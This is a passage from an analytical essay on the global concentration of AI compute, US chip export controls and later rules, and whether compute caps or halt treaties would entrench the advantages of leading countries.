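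Other evidence comes fairly close to the coalitions' number. The two shares in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* add up to about 90 per cent, but they measure where the machines are rather than who owns them. Epoch AI's ownership figures for the five American companies and all Chinese ones total roughly 76 per cent, and other American firms such as xAI and CoreWeave would raise that by an uncertain amount. The coalitions are right that ownership is highly concentrated, though nobody has shown that the American and Chinese share exceeds 90 per cent. Grouping the two countries together also hides a large difference, since the five American companies own more than 12 times as much compute as all Chinese companies combined.

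### Hosting, owning and having access

A country hosts compute when the machines are on its territory. It owns compute when its companies or government own the hardware, and it has access when people there can run their work on the machines, wherever they are. These measures can differ widely. For example, 63 of the 87 cloud regions that American companies ran at the end of 2024 were outside the United States.

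In February 2026, the Emirati state-owned technology group G42 agreed to set up a supercomputer in India with an Emirati university and the American chip company Cerebras (Joshi 2026, *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*). India will host the machine under its own rules, which require the data to stay in the country. The project is meant to speed up Indian research, so India also gains access to computing power. However, it will depend on Abu Dhabi for finance and on an American supplier for hardware.

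Many developers use compute that they don't own and that is outside their country. Qhala, a Kenyan start-up building a language model for African languages, rents compute from data centres outside Africa. Satariano and Mozur reported that its employees try to fit their work into the morning because data moves faster while most American programmers are asleep. Renting is also expensive. The World Bank quotes an Amazon price of $98 an hour for a virtual machine with H100 chips.

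OpenAI and Anthropic also rent almost all their compute from cloud companies, so renting is not in itself a sign of weakness. But they have the money and contracts to secure huge quantities of it, while a Kenyan start-up has much less bargaining power if a provider raises its prices or a foreign government restricts the service. Kwet's complaint about dependency would therefore still apply to a country whose developers could rent all the chips they needed.

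### What a state gains by hosting

Hosting data centres gives a government territorial jurisdiction, the legal authority over what happens within its borders. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that a country in the Compute North could require developers to submit their algorithms and data for an audit before they start a training run in a local data centre. That could influence AI systems sold worldwide. Countries in the Compute South could decide which systems may run on local machines but would have less say over how developers build them. Governments in the Compute Desert have no local cloud provider to impose such rules on. Norway has taken a first step towards such rules by requiring data-centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

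A small host country may have less power over training than this suggests. If developers can easily send their training jobs abroad, they can avoid a country whose audits they dislike. Systems that must respond quickly, such as voice assistants, work better on machines close to the user, so a government may have more power over how AI is run than over how it is trained.

Foreign governments can also claim authority over a data centre's operator. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American law enforcement agencies can issue warrants for data held by American companies anywhere in the world. To estimate how far such authority could extend, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. They found that American companies operated 18 per cent of them. Weighted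 by investment, the share was 48 per cent, and for projects with a reported AI use it was 56 per cent. Chinese companies accounted for 5 per cent of total investment.

The estimate is rough because Richardson and colleagues used investment as a proxy for computing power, thought they had probably undercounted Chinese operators, and could not identify the operator for 36 per cent of the investment. It still indicates that a government can pay for a data centre in the name of sovereignty and share authority over it with the US government.

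A host country can also agree to give up some of its authority. Estonia keeps copies of critical government data on its own hardware in Luxembourg, which grants the site the same rights as an embassy. A poorer country could in principle seek similar terms for AI compute abroad, but it would need a willing host and the money to buy the machines.

### Countries that do not fit the North–South line

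China, a middle-income country, ranks first or second in most of these counts. Its LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen took first place in a June 2026 ranking, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). A year earlier, the World Bank estimated that China had only 2 per cent of the capacity of the world's top 500 supercomputers, but warned that this figure was probably too low. Such rankings are a poor measure of computing capacity for frontier AI, since most scientific supercomputers were not designed to train it.

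In October 2023 the United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions but no AI chips for hire in any of them, which put it in the Compute Desert. By 2026 its state-owned company G42 was exporting compute to India and had joined Microsoft in building a data centre in Kenya. Money and cheap energy helped, but the Emirates also needed American permission to buy the chips. Saudi Arabia, which was in the Compute South in 2023, has since obtained more American chips in the same way.

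Other countries are hard to classify for different reasons. Taiwan was in the Compute South, even though its factories dominate the production of advanced AI chips. Norway, Belgium and Spain were in the Compute Desert, but they have the wealth and diplomatic influence to make up for it. Malaysia, along with China and Indonesia, has become a leading site for new data centres in emerging markets, according to the IFC's *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets*. American and Chinese companies are responsible for much of the construction in Malaysia, so the country hosts far more compute than it owns.

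A limit that held every country at its present level would leave China and the Gulf states with far more compute than most of Africa. Middle-income countries other than China and India have 48 per cent of the world's people but about 1 per cent of the capacity of the top 500 supercomputers. Low-income countries have none. Cassava, a company founded by a Zimbabwean billionaire, is spending $500 million on five AI data centres across Africa and expects them to meet 10 to 20 per cent of the region's demand.

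## Export controls and the charge of selective exclusion

Export controls restrict buyers by country, so critics do not have to infer exclusion from the controls' effects. The dispute is about how much the restricted countries lose and whether the reasons for restricting them are good enough.

The most ambitious export control so far was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the Diffusion Rule. The outgoing Biden administration issued it in January 2025, and the next administration dropped it four months later, before companies had to comply. It is still a good test of the charge of selective exclusion because the bureau published exact quantities for most countries and explained how it arrived at some of them.

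### Three groups of countries

Earlier American controls required licences to export advanced AI chips to China and other countries the US government considered risky. The Diffusion Rule extended this requirement worldwide but relaxed it for some countries more than others.

The first group consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and twelve countries in western and northern Europe. Companies based there could generally buy the best chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on. The group included no country in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East, South Asia or South-East Asia.

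At the other extreme, the bureau kept its existing policy of presuming that it would refuse licences to export AI chips to Macau and countries under an American arms embargo. These included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also some very poor countries, such as Haiti, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the world's main supplier of cobalt.

All other countries fell into a middle group, and the bureau capped the quantity they could buy. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* lists the group's size as about 120 countries. It included India, Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia, as well as Switzerland, Poland, Portugal and Israel.

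The bureau gave two criteria for the first group. A country had to have measures against diversion, the resale or transfer of advanced technology to forbidden users. It also needed an environment that would encourage companies to use AI in ways that served the security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. A country could meet the first criterion through better customs enforcement, but the second depended on its relationship with Washington.

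### What Kenya could have bought

The bureau set its limits in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores a little under 16,000. The table converts the TPP limits into chip counts. Newer chips have higher scores, so fewer of them would have reached each limit.

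| Route for a middle-group country | What the limit applied to | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | Each buyer, each year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | All licensed sales to the country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences after government assurances | The same | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated end user | Each approved company, in each country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
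| Universal validated end user | Each approved company based in the first group | 7 per cent of the company's AI computing power in any one country | Depends on the company |

A university in Nairobi that wanted 32 H100s for a medical model would have used about 2 per cent of the small-order limit. It would have certified to the seller that its purchases for the year were below the limit, and the seller would have sent the certificate to the bureau within 30 days of shipping. Neither would have needed a licence. But the exception did not cover sales through distributors, which could have been a problem for a university that normally buys its computers from a local dealer.

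A Kenyan company could have used the same exception to buy about 1,700 H100s a year. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 a chip, a year's purchase would have cost more than $50 million. Running at half their rated speed, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's threshold, in about four and a half months.

An order for 10,000 H100s would have required a licence, which the bureau would have presumed in favour of granting. The sale would have used about a fifth of Kenya's national allocation, the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. Once licensed sales reached that limit, the bureau would have refused further applications. The Kenyan government could have raised the limit, at most to double, by giving the US government assurances about how it would protect the chips. In a single data centre, 50,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under seven weeks.

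A data-centre operator that passed a security review could also become a validated end user, whose chips would not count towards the national allocation. A Kenyan operator could apply for national status and receive a separate limit for each country in which it built. An American or British operator could apply for universal status, which allowed it to build in any middle-group country under one authorisation. It had to keep at least three quarters of its AI computing power in first-group countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

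These percentages would have favoured very large foreign companies. A company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could have installed 70,000 of them in Kenya, more than all the country's ordinary licensed buyers together could have bought over three years.

The bureau added no restriction on using AI models over the internet, which is how most people use them. But buyers in allied countries who used the licence exemption had to certify that they would not rent customers based outside the first group enough computing power to train a frontier model. The bureau also put export controls on the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them. A Kenyan developer could use such a model through a foreign company's service but would have had little chance of obtaining a copy.

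### The defence of the controls

The bureau's first concern was China's armed forces. It first restricted chip sales in 2022, after concluding that foreign military and intelligence services would use advanced AI to plan operations, run autonomous weapons and watch their own citizens. By 2025 it also feared that the next generation of models would help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons.

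A ban that applies only to China is easy to get round if someone elsewhere can buy the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited public reports that Chinese companies had got round controls through subsidiaries in countries without them. A worldwide licence would let officials see where large orders went. A national quota would limit how much could leak through any one country, and higher limits for validated operators would give companies a reason to accept security inspections.

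Defenders of the controls can also point to what the bureau left unrestricted. It said that buyers in the middle group could still develop any model short of the frontier, and that slower diffusion would give governments time to understand each generation of models before the means of building them spread. It presented the exemptions for small orders and online services as a way for other countries to get the economic benefits of AI.

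Fear of smuggling is a good reason to make large buyers register and guard their chips, but a weaker reason to limit operators that have already passed the security review. The bureau limited those operators too, setting their ceilings "approximately 12 months, or one generation" behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. It argued that some risk of theft remains even when the owner is trustworthy and the country is an ally, but companies that stayed within the first group had no such ceiling. The bureau also named American technological leadership as a purpose of the rule, citing the export law's statement that national security requires it. The delay makes more sense as a way of keeping that lead than as a precaution against theft.

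How well the controls have held back China is disputed. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir points out that within a year of the tighter controls the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, which the controls were supposed to prevent. He concludes that capability "migrated rather than disappeared". But a phone chip is weak evidence about frontier training. Chinese companies have a small share of the world's AI compute, which is consistent with the controls having reduced the quantity of hardware in China without stopping Chinese developers from building good models.

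### Security through scarcity

In *The LLM Mirage*, Berkeley researchers Gupta and Reddie (2026) make the most direct published argument that these controls hold back the Global South. The title refers to the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the compute used to build it. They trace this belief to research that found language models improve predictably with scale. Officials then adopted compute as a measure of danger, partly because they could count and license chips, whereas a user's intentions are hard to observe.

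Gupta and Reddie's argument about the Global South relies on securitization, a concept from international relations. To securitize an issue is to present it as an existential threat in order to justify exceptional measures. A government that restricts chips as an ordinary trade matter would have to weigh the harm to foreign buyers. If it describes the chips as a route to weapons of mass destruction, that harm seems minor, and questioning the restriction can look irresponsible. They argue that institutions in the Global North have led the securitization of AI and defined safety in terms of frontier competition and existential risk.

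In their view, the result is a policy of security through scarcity, which countries in the Global South experience as "enforced technological underdevelopment". Compute thresholds keep local innovators out, so these countries have to rent software and infrastructure from Northern companies. The policy also does not address harms that people in these countries already face. African, Asian and Latin American governments continue to receive surveillance tools that need little computing power, and can use them for heavy-handed policing and to suppress dissent.

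This last point is persuasive, because a limit on large clusters of chips does not restrict a camera system that runs on cheap hardware. The claim about underdevelopment is less well supported, because Gupta and Reddie describe the Diffusion Rule's tiers and quotas but do not work out what a particular country could have bought.

Some of Gupta and Reddie's other evidence also weakens the charge of selective exclusion. They argue that compute is a poor measure of military danger, citing small models that Ukraine's armed forces use on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200, the H100's successor. They add that Chinese developers trained DeepSeek-R1 and Hunyuan-Large, both leading models, on chips that complied with export controls. If modest hardware is enough for these purposes, it should also be enough for a good deal of civilian development in Kenya or Peru. Gupta and Reddie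 could reply that the most valuable commercial services need far more compute, but that would be a narrower complaint about access to frontier AI.

### How the charge fares against the quotas

For most low-income countries, the Diffusion Rule's quotas were much higher than anything local buyers could afford. The chips that a single middle-group country could have imported under ordinary licences would have cost about $1.6 billion at 2025 prices. Cassava's $500 million programme for five African data centres would pay for about 16,000 H100s, less than a third of that quota, even if the company spent the whole budget on chips. Lack of money and electricity would have limited these countries' imports long before the quotas did. The exception was the embargoed group, where a Congolese university could not have used even the small-order route.

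The charge is stronger for large middle-income countries. The bureau gave every middle-group country the same default allocation regardless of population, which came to about one H100 for every eight people in Iceland and one for every 29,000 in India. India could have obtained more through government assurances and validated operators, but both routes required approval from American officials. France needed no such approval to build up its industry.

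The quotas would also have tightened relative to the frontier. The limit for a validated company rose eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, but the ordinary allocation was a fixed total for the whole period, while frontier training runs were likely to keep growing. Falling costs would have softened the effect. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) estimates that an expensive AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly 12 months. A country with a fixed stock of chips could therefore have kept building more capable models while falling further behind the leaders. Critics are right that the rule would have kept most countries from competing at the frontier, as the bureau intended. But nearly all countries in the middle group could still have developed AI, contrary to the claim that the rule would have prevented it.

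The dividing line only partly followed colonial history. Belgium, France, the Netherlands, Spain and Britain were in the first group, and almost all of their former colonies in Africa, Asia and Latin America were outside it. But Portugal, which ruled an empire for five centuries, was in the middle group with its former colonies Brazil and Angola. South Korea and Ireland, both once under foreign rule, were in the first group. Alliance with the United States explains the list better. Some of those alliances may have grown out of an older hierarchy, as a theorist of coloniality could argue, but that does not explain why Poland and Switzerland were left out of the first group.

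The rule's treatment of ownership fits the critics' case better. A large American cloud company could build data centres across the middle group of countries under one authorisation, while a local competitor had to apply for a status with fixed ceilings. Under Kwet's theory, dependency comes from foreign ownership of infrastructure, so this would be a serious harm even if the country had plenty of chips. This objection applies his premises to the rule. He did not make it in his main works on digital colonialism, which appeared before January 2025.

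### Rescission and sales to China

In May 2025 the Trump administration told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised to formally rescind and replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Gupta and Reddie recount that the Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau, said the rule burdened industry and damaged diplomatic relations. The department did not argue that the security risks had gone away. Its diplomatic reason comes close to the critics' complaint, since the countries in the middle group had the most cause for offence.

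In December 2025 the administration agreed to let approved customers in China buy H200s in return for a share of the revenue. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into the regulations. Officials would now review applications to sell the H200 and its equivalents to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming refusal.

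The bureau's reversal on chip sales is awkward for anyone who defends the quotas on security grounds. It had planned to ration chips in countries such as Kenya partly because some might end up in China, but a year later it was willing to consider allowing sales of similar chips directly to China. Gupta and Reddie take the reversal as evidence that officials had never defined the danger precisely enough to be held to their definition, which allowed security policy to turn into a negotiation over industrial advantage. Licensed sales may be preferable to smuggling because they at least let Washington choose the customer, but that does not show that the Chinese military would gain nothing from them.

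### The order that took Anthropic's models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to stop all foreigners, including those living in the United States, from using two of its finished models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. To make sure it complied, Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers, including Americans.

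According to Anthropic's account, published by MLex (2026), the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government lifted the controls about two and a half weeks later. By 1 July Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 returned on different terms, with the government clearing it for American organisations and Anthropic saying it would coordinate with officials on access for more partners at home and abroad.

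The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the order as an escalation and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality. The order distinguished Americans from all other nationalities, so a British bank and a Kenyan start-up were in the same position, which makes it a poor example of discrimination against the Global South in particular.

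In 2025 the bureau defended the Diffusion Rule against worries about exclusion partly by pointing out that people everywhere could still reach the most advanced models online. The same department damaged that defence in 2026 when it withdrew this access from every foreigner at once. A country that relies on foreign AI services because it cannot build its own would have to plan for this happening again. A richer country might keep a domestic model in reserve, or have enough influence in Washington to regain access sooner.

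### New licences in November 2026

The promised replacement was issued in parts. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives its purpose as preventing buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

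According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires sellers anywhere to obtain a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Operators already providing that much have 90 days to obtain a licence or risk further restrictions. The rule also restores pre-2025 licence requirements for several groups of countries, including the Gulf states, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion.

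For those five countries, the new rule is in one respect more selective than the old one. A Brazilian company that wants advanced chips for a data centre in São Paulo needs a licence, while an American company building next door can qualify for an exclusion, in which case the seller only has to report the transaction. The government may well approve most licence applications, but the rule still gives the American company an advantage in speed and certainty that has nothing to do with how well either data centre guards its chips.

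The burden has also shifted towards countries such as Malaysia and Brazil that were already attracting data centres. Their ability to attract and run large numbers of chips gives them a chance of developing an AI industry, but it has also made them likely places for diversion. Most poorer countries now face fewer American restrictions than they would have under the Diffusion Rule. The university in Nairobi can order its 32 H100s without a licence or an annual limit, but one in São Paulo would apparently need a licence for the same order, because the November rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule's exceptions.

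## Whether a cap or a halt would freeze existing advantages

A compute cap or a halt treaty would set the same limit in Boston, Beijing and Nairobi, unlike export controls, which treat buyers differently according to their country. Critics can still object that the same limit affects people differently when some are already far ahead. This objection, the freeze charge, is that a restriction on AI locks in the lead of those who already have one.

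The argument runs as follows:

1. A few countries lead in AI.
2. The rule would stop the others from catching up.
3. The leaders would keep the models, chips and know-how they already have.
4. That lead would give them lasting power.
5. The rule would therefore entrench inequality between countries.

Critics are right that a few countries lead in AI compute, as every count shows. The companies that build the models are also concentrated in wealthy countries. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) points out that even second-tier developers, such as Mistral in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, are headquartered there. Whether the rest of the critics' argument holds depends on how a particular rule is worded and on what would happen without it.

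### Who has made the charge

The clearest published versions of this argument come from China, though they attack the American companies' call for slower development rather than a cap or a halt. Four days after Amodei's September essay, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported the views of Chinese experts in the state-run newspaper Global Times. The experts thought that both the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who opposed a moratorium aimed to contain China and preserve American technological hegemony.

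Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) followed two days later and accused the companies of wanting to maintain their market dominance. As evidence, it noted that they were expanding their computing power, developing new models and preparing to sell shares to the public while calling for restraint. This is awkward for the companies but does not settle their motives, because a company that expects its rivals to keep building has a reason to do the same until a limit binds all of them.

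American politicians have the opposite fear. Qi also reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China. Johnson's objection applies to a halt that binds only American companies, while the Chinese experts' objection applies to one that binds everybody while American companies are ahead. Muhammad Amir asked in an article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs whether Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead.

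Some Chinese advisers reject restraint on broader grounds. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum in December that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy instead of holding it back. His argument would apply to a slowdown even if China were in the lead.

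China has its own frontier developers, so its complaint is about being kept in second place. Published versions of the argument that concern poorer countries are harder to find. Gupta and Reddie argue that compute thresholds keep innovators in the Global South out, but they write mainly about American export policy. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026), which reports on a workshop of experts, says that high capital costs and export restrictions "effectively lock the Global South and smaller nations out" of AI. It also says the current AI race reproduces colonial dynamics, which could equally be a reason to stop the race.

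Anyone who objects on behalf of Kenya or Peru that a halt treaty would freeze existing advantages has to reconstruct the argument from the critics' premises. Kwet argues that owning infrastructure brings power over those who depend on it. Mohamed and colleagues argue that a policy dispossesses people if it concentrates assets or rights in a minority. Neither made the argument about halt treaties in the works that set out these ideas.

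### What the draft treaty would permit

The draft treaty linked to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is detailed enough to test the charge that a cap or halt would freeze existing advantages. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The book's website hosts *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and Scher and colleagues later published a longer version as a paper. Similar proposals go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), in which Miotti and Wasil borrowed principles from agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons.

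The two versions of the draft use the same main limits, which the drafters describe as best guesses.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions |
| New training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Permitted after reporting and approval |
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | Permitted without approval |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited above 10²³ FLOP |
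| Cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Permitted only in a declared, monitored facility |
| Running a model that predates the treaty | Permitted |

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had already trained above the 10²⁴ ceiling by mid-2025. The draft would grandfather these models, meaning they could stay in use despite exceeding the new limit. Scher and colleagues support this mainly because developers have published the weights of many of these models, and no government can recall every copy. Governments could still stop anyone from greatly improving the models, so the draft sets a lower ceiling for further training.

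This reasoning applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download, but not to closed models. A company runs those on its own servers and can switch them off, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026. Keeping closed models must therefore be justified by the paper's other aim, preserving access to AI applications that are already in use and appear safe. The draft does not oblige owners to share closed models, so a country that joined would gain access to one it had not trained only if the owner agreed.

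The leaders would also keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands, as long as inspectors could monitor them. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. The university laboratory with 32 H100s, for example, might no longer be able to keep its machines on campus.

Countries that joined could buy more chips, and the draft treaty presumes that officials would approve these sales, but not sales of chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues explain that AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a country long after it left the treaty. The treaty's governing council could also limit world production of AI chips to replacements and modest growth. The paper also recommends that governments act now to make sure that advanced chip development and supply chains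 "remain in a small group of countries".

The recommendation has a safety purpose, since fewer factories are easier to monitor, but it would also leave most countries permanently dependent on foreign suppliers, which is Kwet's complaint. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, treats this concentration of supply as an advantage. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that a ban is enforceable partly because Western countries and like-minded democracies control the supply chain.

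Know-how would spread more slowly as well. The website version restricts any research that would make frontier models more capable or AI cheaper to develop. The paper restricts only research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. Both versions forbid countries to publish, teach or fund research that the treaty's authority has banned. Engineers at the leading companies would keep what they had learned but could not legally pass some of it on.

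The draft allows more useful work than the word "halt" suggests. The paper encourages research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general capabilities. The authority could also approve exceptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

A country far behind the frontier could still train models up to the ceiling. Running at half their rated speed, 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three weeks. The chips would have cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, and Cassava's budget for its five African data centres would pay for many times that number. But the country could not train a general-purpose model as large as the closed models that American and Chinese companies would be allowed to keep.

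### A worked example

An example with two invented countries can show how much of an advantage a rule would freeze. The leader's largest training run starts at 10²⁷ FLOP and grows fourfold each year, which matches Ansari's figure of a doubling about every six months. The follower's largest run starts 1,000 times smaller, at 10²⁴ FLOP, and doubles each year.

Without any rule, the ratio doubles every year, because the leader's runs quadruple and the follower's double. After three years it is 1,000 × 2³, or 8,000. The table compares this with four possible rules, based on the largest model each country can still use.

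| Rule | Leader after three years | Follower after three years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 6.4 × 10²⁸ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 8,000 |
| Only the follower stops | 6.4 × 10²⁸ | 10²⁴ | 64,000 |
| Both stop where they are | 10²⁷ | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| Common cap of 10²⁵, leader keeps its old model | 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 125 |
| Common cap of 10²⁵, leader withdraws its old model | 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.25 |

The follower fares worst under a rule that binds it alone, as a perfectly enforced export control would. Political conditions favour such rules. Shortly before the September summit, Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that neither president seemed interested in slowing down, while American export controls were already in force.

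Stopping both countries where they are literally freezes the ratio at 1,000, an eighth of what it would have been without a rule. The ratio would have grown without a rule because the follower was falling behind. If the follower's runs were instead growing fourfold each year and the leader's were doubling, the ratio would fall to 125 in three years without any rule. A freeze would then prevent the follower from catching up.

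The charge that a cap or halt would freeze existing advantages therefore depends on whether a country is gaining on the leader. It applies better to China than to most of the countries that critics of AI colonialism have in mind. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company could catch up within months of an American pause. Countries with very little compute are much further behind, and the largest American companies' share of the world's AI computing power has been growing.

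A smaller ratio does not by itself make the follower better off. If both countries stop, the follower has a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 8 × 10²⁴. A hospital that needs a model to read scans gains nothing from the leader having a weaker model too. The ratio matters more where countries compete, as in export markets or war.

Under a common cap of 10²⁵, the leader in the example cannot start a larger run, while the follower keeps growing and would reach the cap after about three years and four months. The ratio would then stay at 100 if the leader had kept its old model, and at 1 if it had not. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposes a ceiling at this level. It would also stop the training of general models with more than 10¹² weights, or with expected capabilities beyond those of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, unless developers could guarantee their safety.

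Grandfathering thus changes the ratio by a factor of 100, far more than the difference between having no rule and stopping both countries. It matters even more under the draft treaty, whose ceiling of 10²⁴ equals the follower's starting level. The follower could not train a larger model, so the ratio would stay at 1,000 for as long as the leader kept its old model.

A lower ceiling may be safer, but it gives followers less room to catch up. Treaty proposals tend to set lower thresholds than existing legislation, according to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). The ceilings could also fall over time, because governments would review the threshold at least once a year under Miotti and Wasil's draft, and the authority in the newer draft could change its thresholds.

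Algorithmic progress is a technical reason to lower the caps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. If an authority lowered a cap of 10²⁵ at the same rate to offset this, the follower would reach the falling cap after about 15 months, and its largest run would use roughly 2.4 × 10²⁴. The leader's old model would have used about 400 times as much compute.

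### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio compares the largest models that two countries have trained, but people in the follower country can also use models trained elsewhere. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Counting it as the follower's best available model would lower the ratio from 1,000 to 200.

The draft treaty would leave the follower free to adapt such a model. It would require no approval for training that uses 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100s can complete in about a week. By the usual rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token (a small piece of text), that is enough to train a model with ten billion weights on about 170 billion tokens, probably far more text than exists online in Swahili.

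Open weights do not remove the leader's advantage, because its best models may stay closed. A halt would also end the supply of larger open models. A country that relies on open models from foreign developers would be left with those released before the treaty, apart from modest improvements.

Better algorithms could also shrink the gap. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third of its previous level each year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP could match today's run of 10²⁷ in a little over four years. A run at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ could match it in a little over six. This assumes that the past trend continues and applies equally to models of every size, neither of which is certain.

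Much algorithmic research needs little hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated how much compute developers had needed for a catalogue of past innovations. Limiting each developer to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. Limiting total operations to the number used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would also have ruled out about half. The paper concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A cap without a research ban would therefore leave followers a way to catch up in capability, if they had enough skilled researchers.

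Scher and colleagues want to close that route because anyone could use it, including someone building a dangerous model. Their research restrictions would prevent a cap from becoming useless as training came to need less compute. If the restrictions worked, they would also preserve the value of the leader's old models for as long as the treaty lasted. They therefore do more than any other part of the draft both to make a halt last and to make grandfathering unfair.

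Chips for running models matter as well. A country with a hundred times as many chips can run roughly a hundred times as many copies of the same model, or let each copy work much longer on a problem. The draft's training limits would not change this. If larger models were forbidden, a country could get more out of AI only by using existing models more widely, and the owners of large data centres could do that most easily.

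Even here, the freeze would be incomplete, because chips wear out or become obsolete. Today's owners would need to keep buying replacements, and other countries could buy some of the new supply. But if the treaty's council limited world production, buyers would compete for a fixed number of chips, and the draft reserves none for poorer countries. The paper does propose access to AI infrastructure as an incentive to join, and its plan for phasing in the treaty includes pooled resources, so that countries would not each need their own programme. It does not specify how much compute any country would receive.

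*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent dangerous training by restricting access to computational resources. Who gained or lost from such a system would depend on who kept access for other purposes, such as running a hospital's diagnostic model.

### Whether the lead would last

Technology leaders do not always stay ahead, so critics who say a cap or halt would freeze existing advantages need to explain why an early lead in AI would bring lasting power. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) offers one explanation. Companies with more compute can build better models, which attract customers and developers, and the revenue pays for the next generation of infrastructure. The high fixed costs keep smaller competitors out.

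This process is already under way without a cap, and a cap would interrupt part of it. The leading company could no longer spend its revenue on training a larger general model, but it could still spend it on data centres, sales staff and products built around its existing model. By the time a competitor trained something comparable, the leader might have contracts with most of the world's large employers. The lead would then last for commercial reasons, which governments could address more easily with competition law than with a compute limit.

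Scher and colleagues argue that having no halt would be worse. If a private company built superintelligence that followed its instructions, they write, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. No other country could expect to catch up. On this view, a halt would preserve today's inequality but prevent a far greater one. The argument depends on superintelligence being possible fairly soon, since a halt that prevented only lesser advances, such as better chatbots, would not have this benefit.

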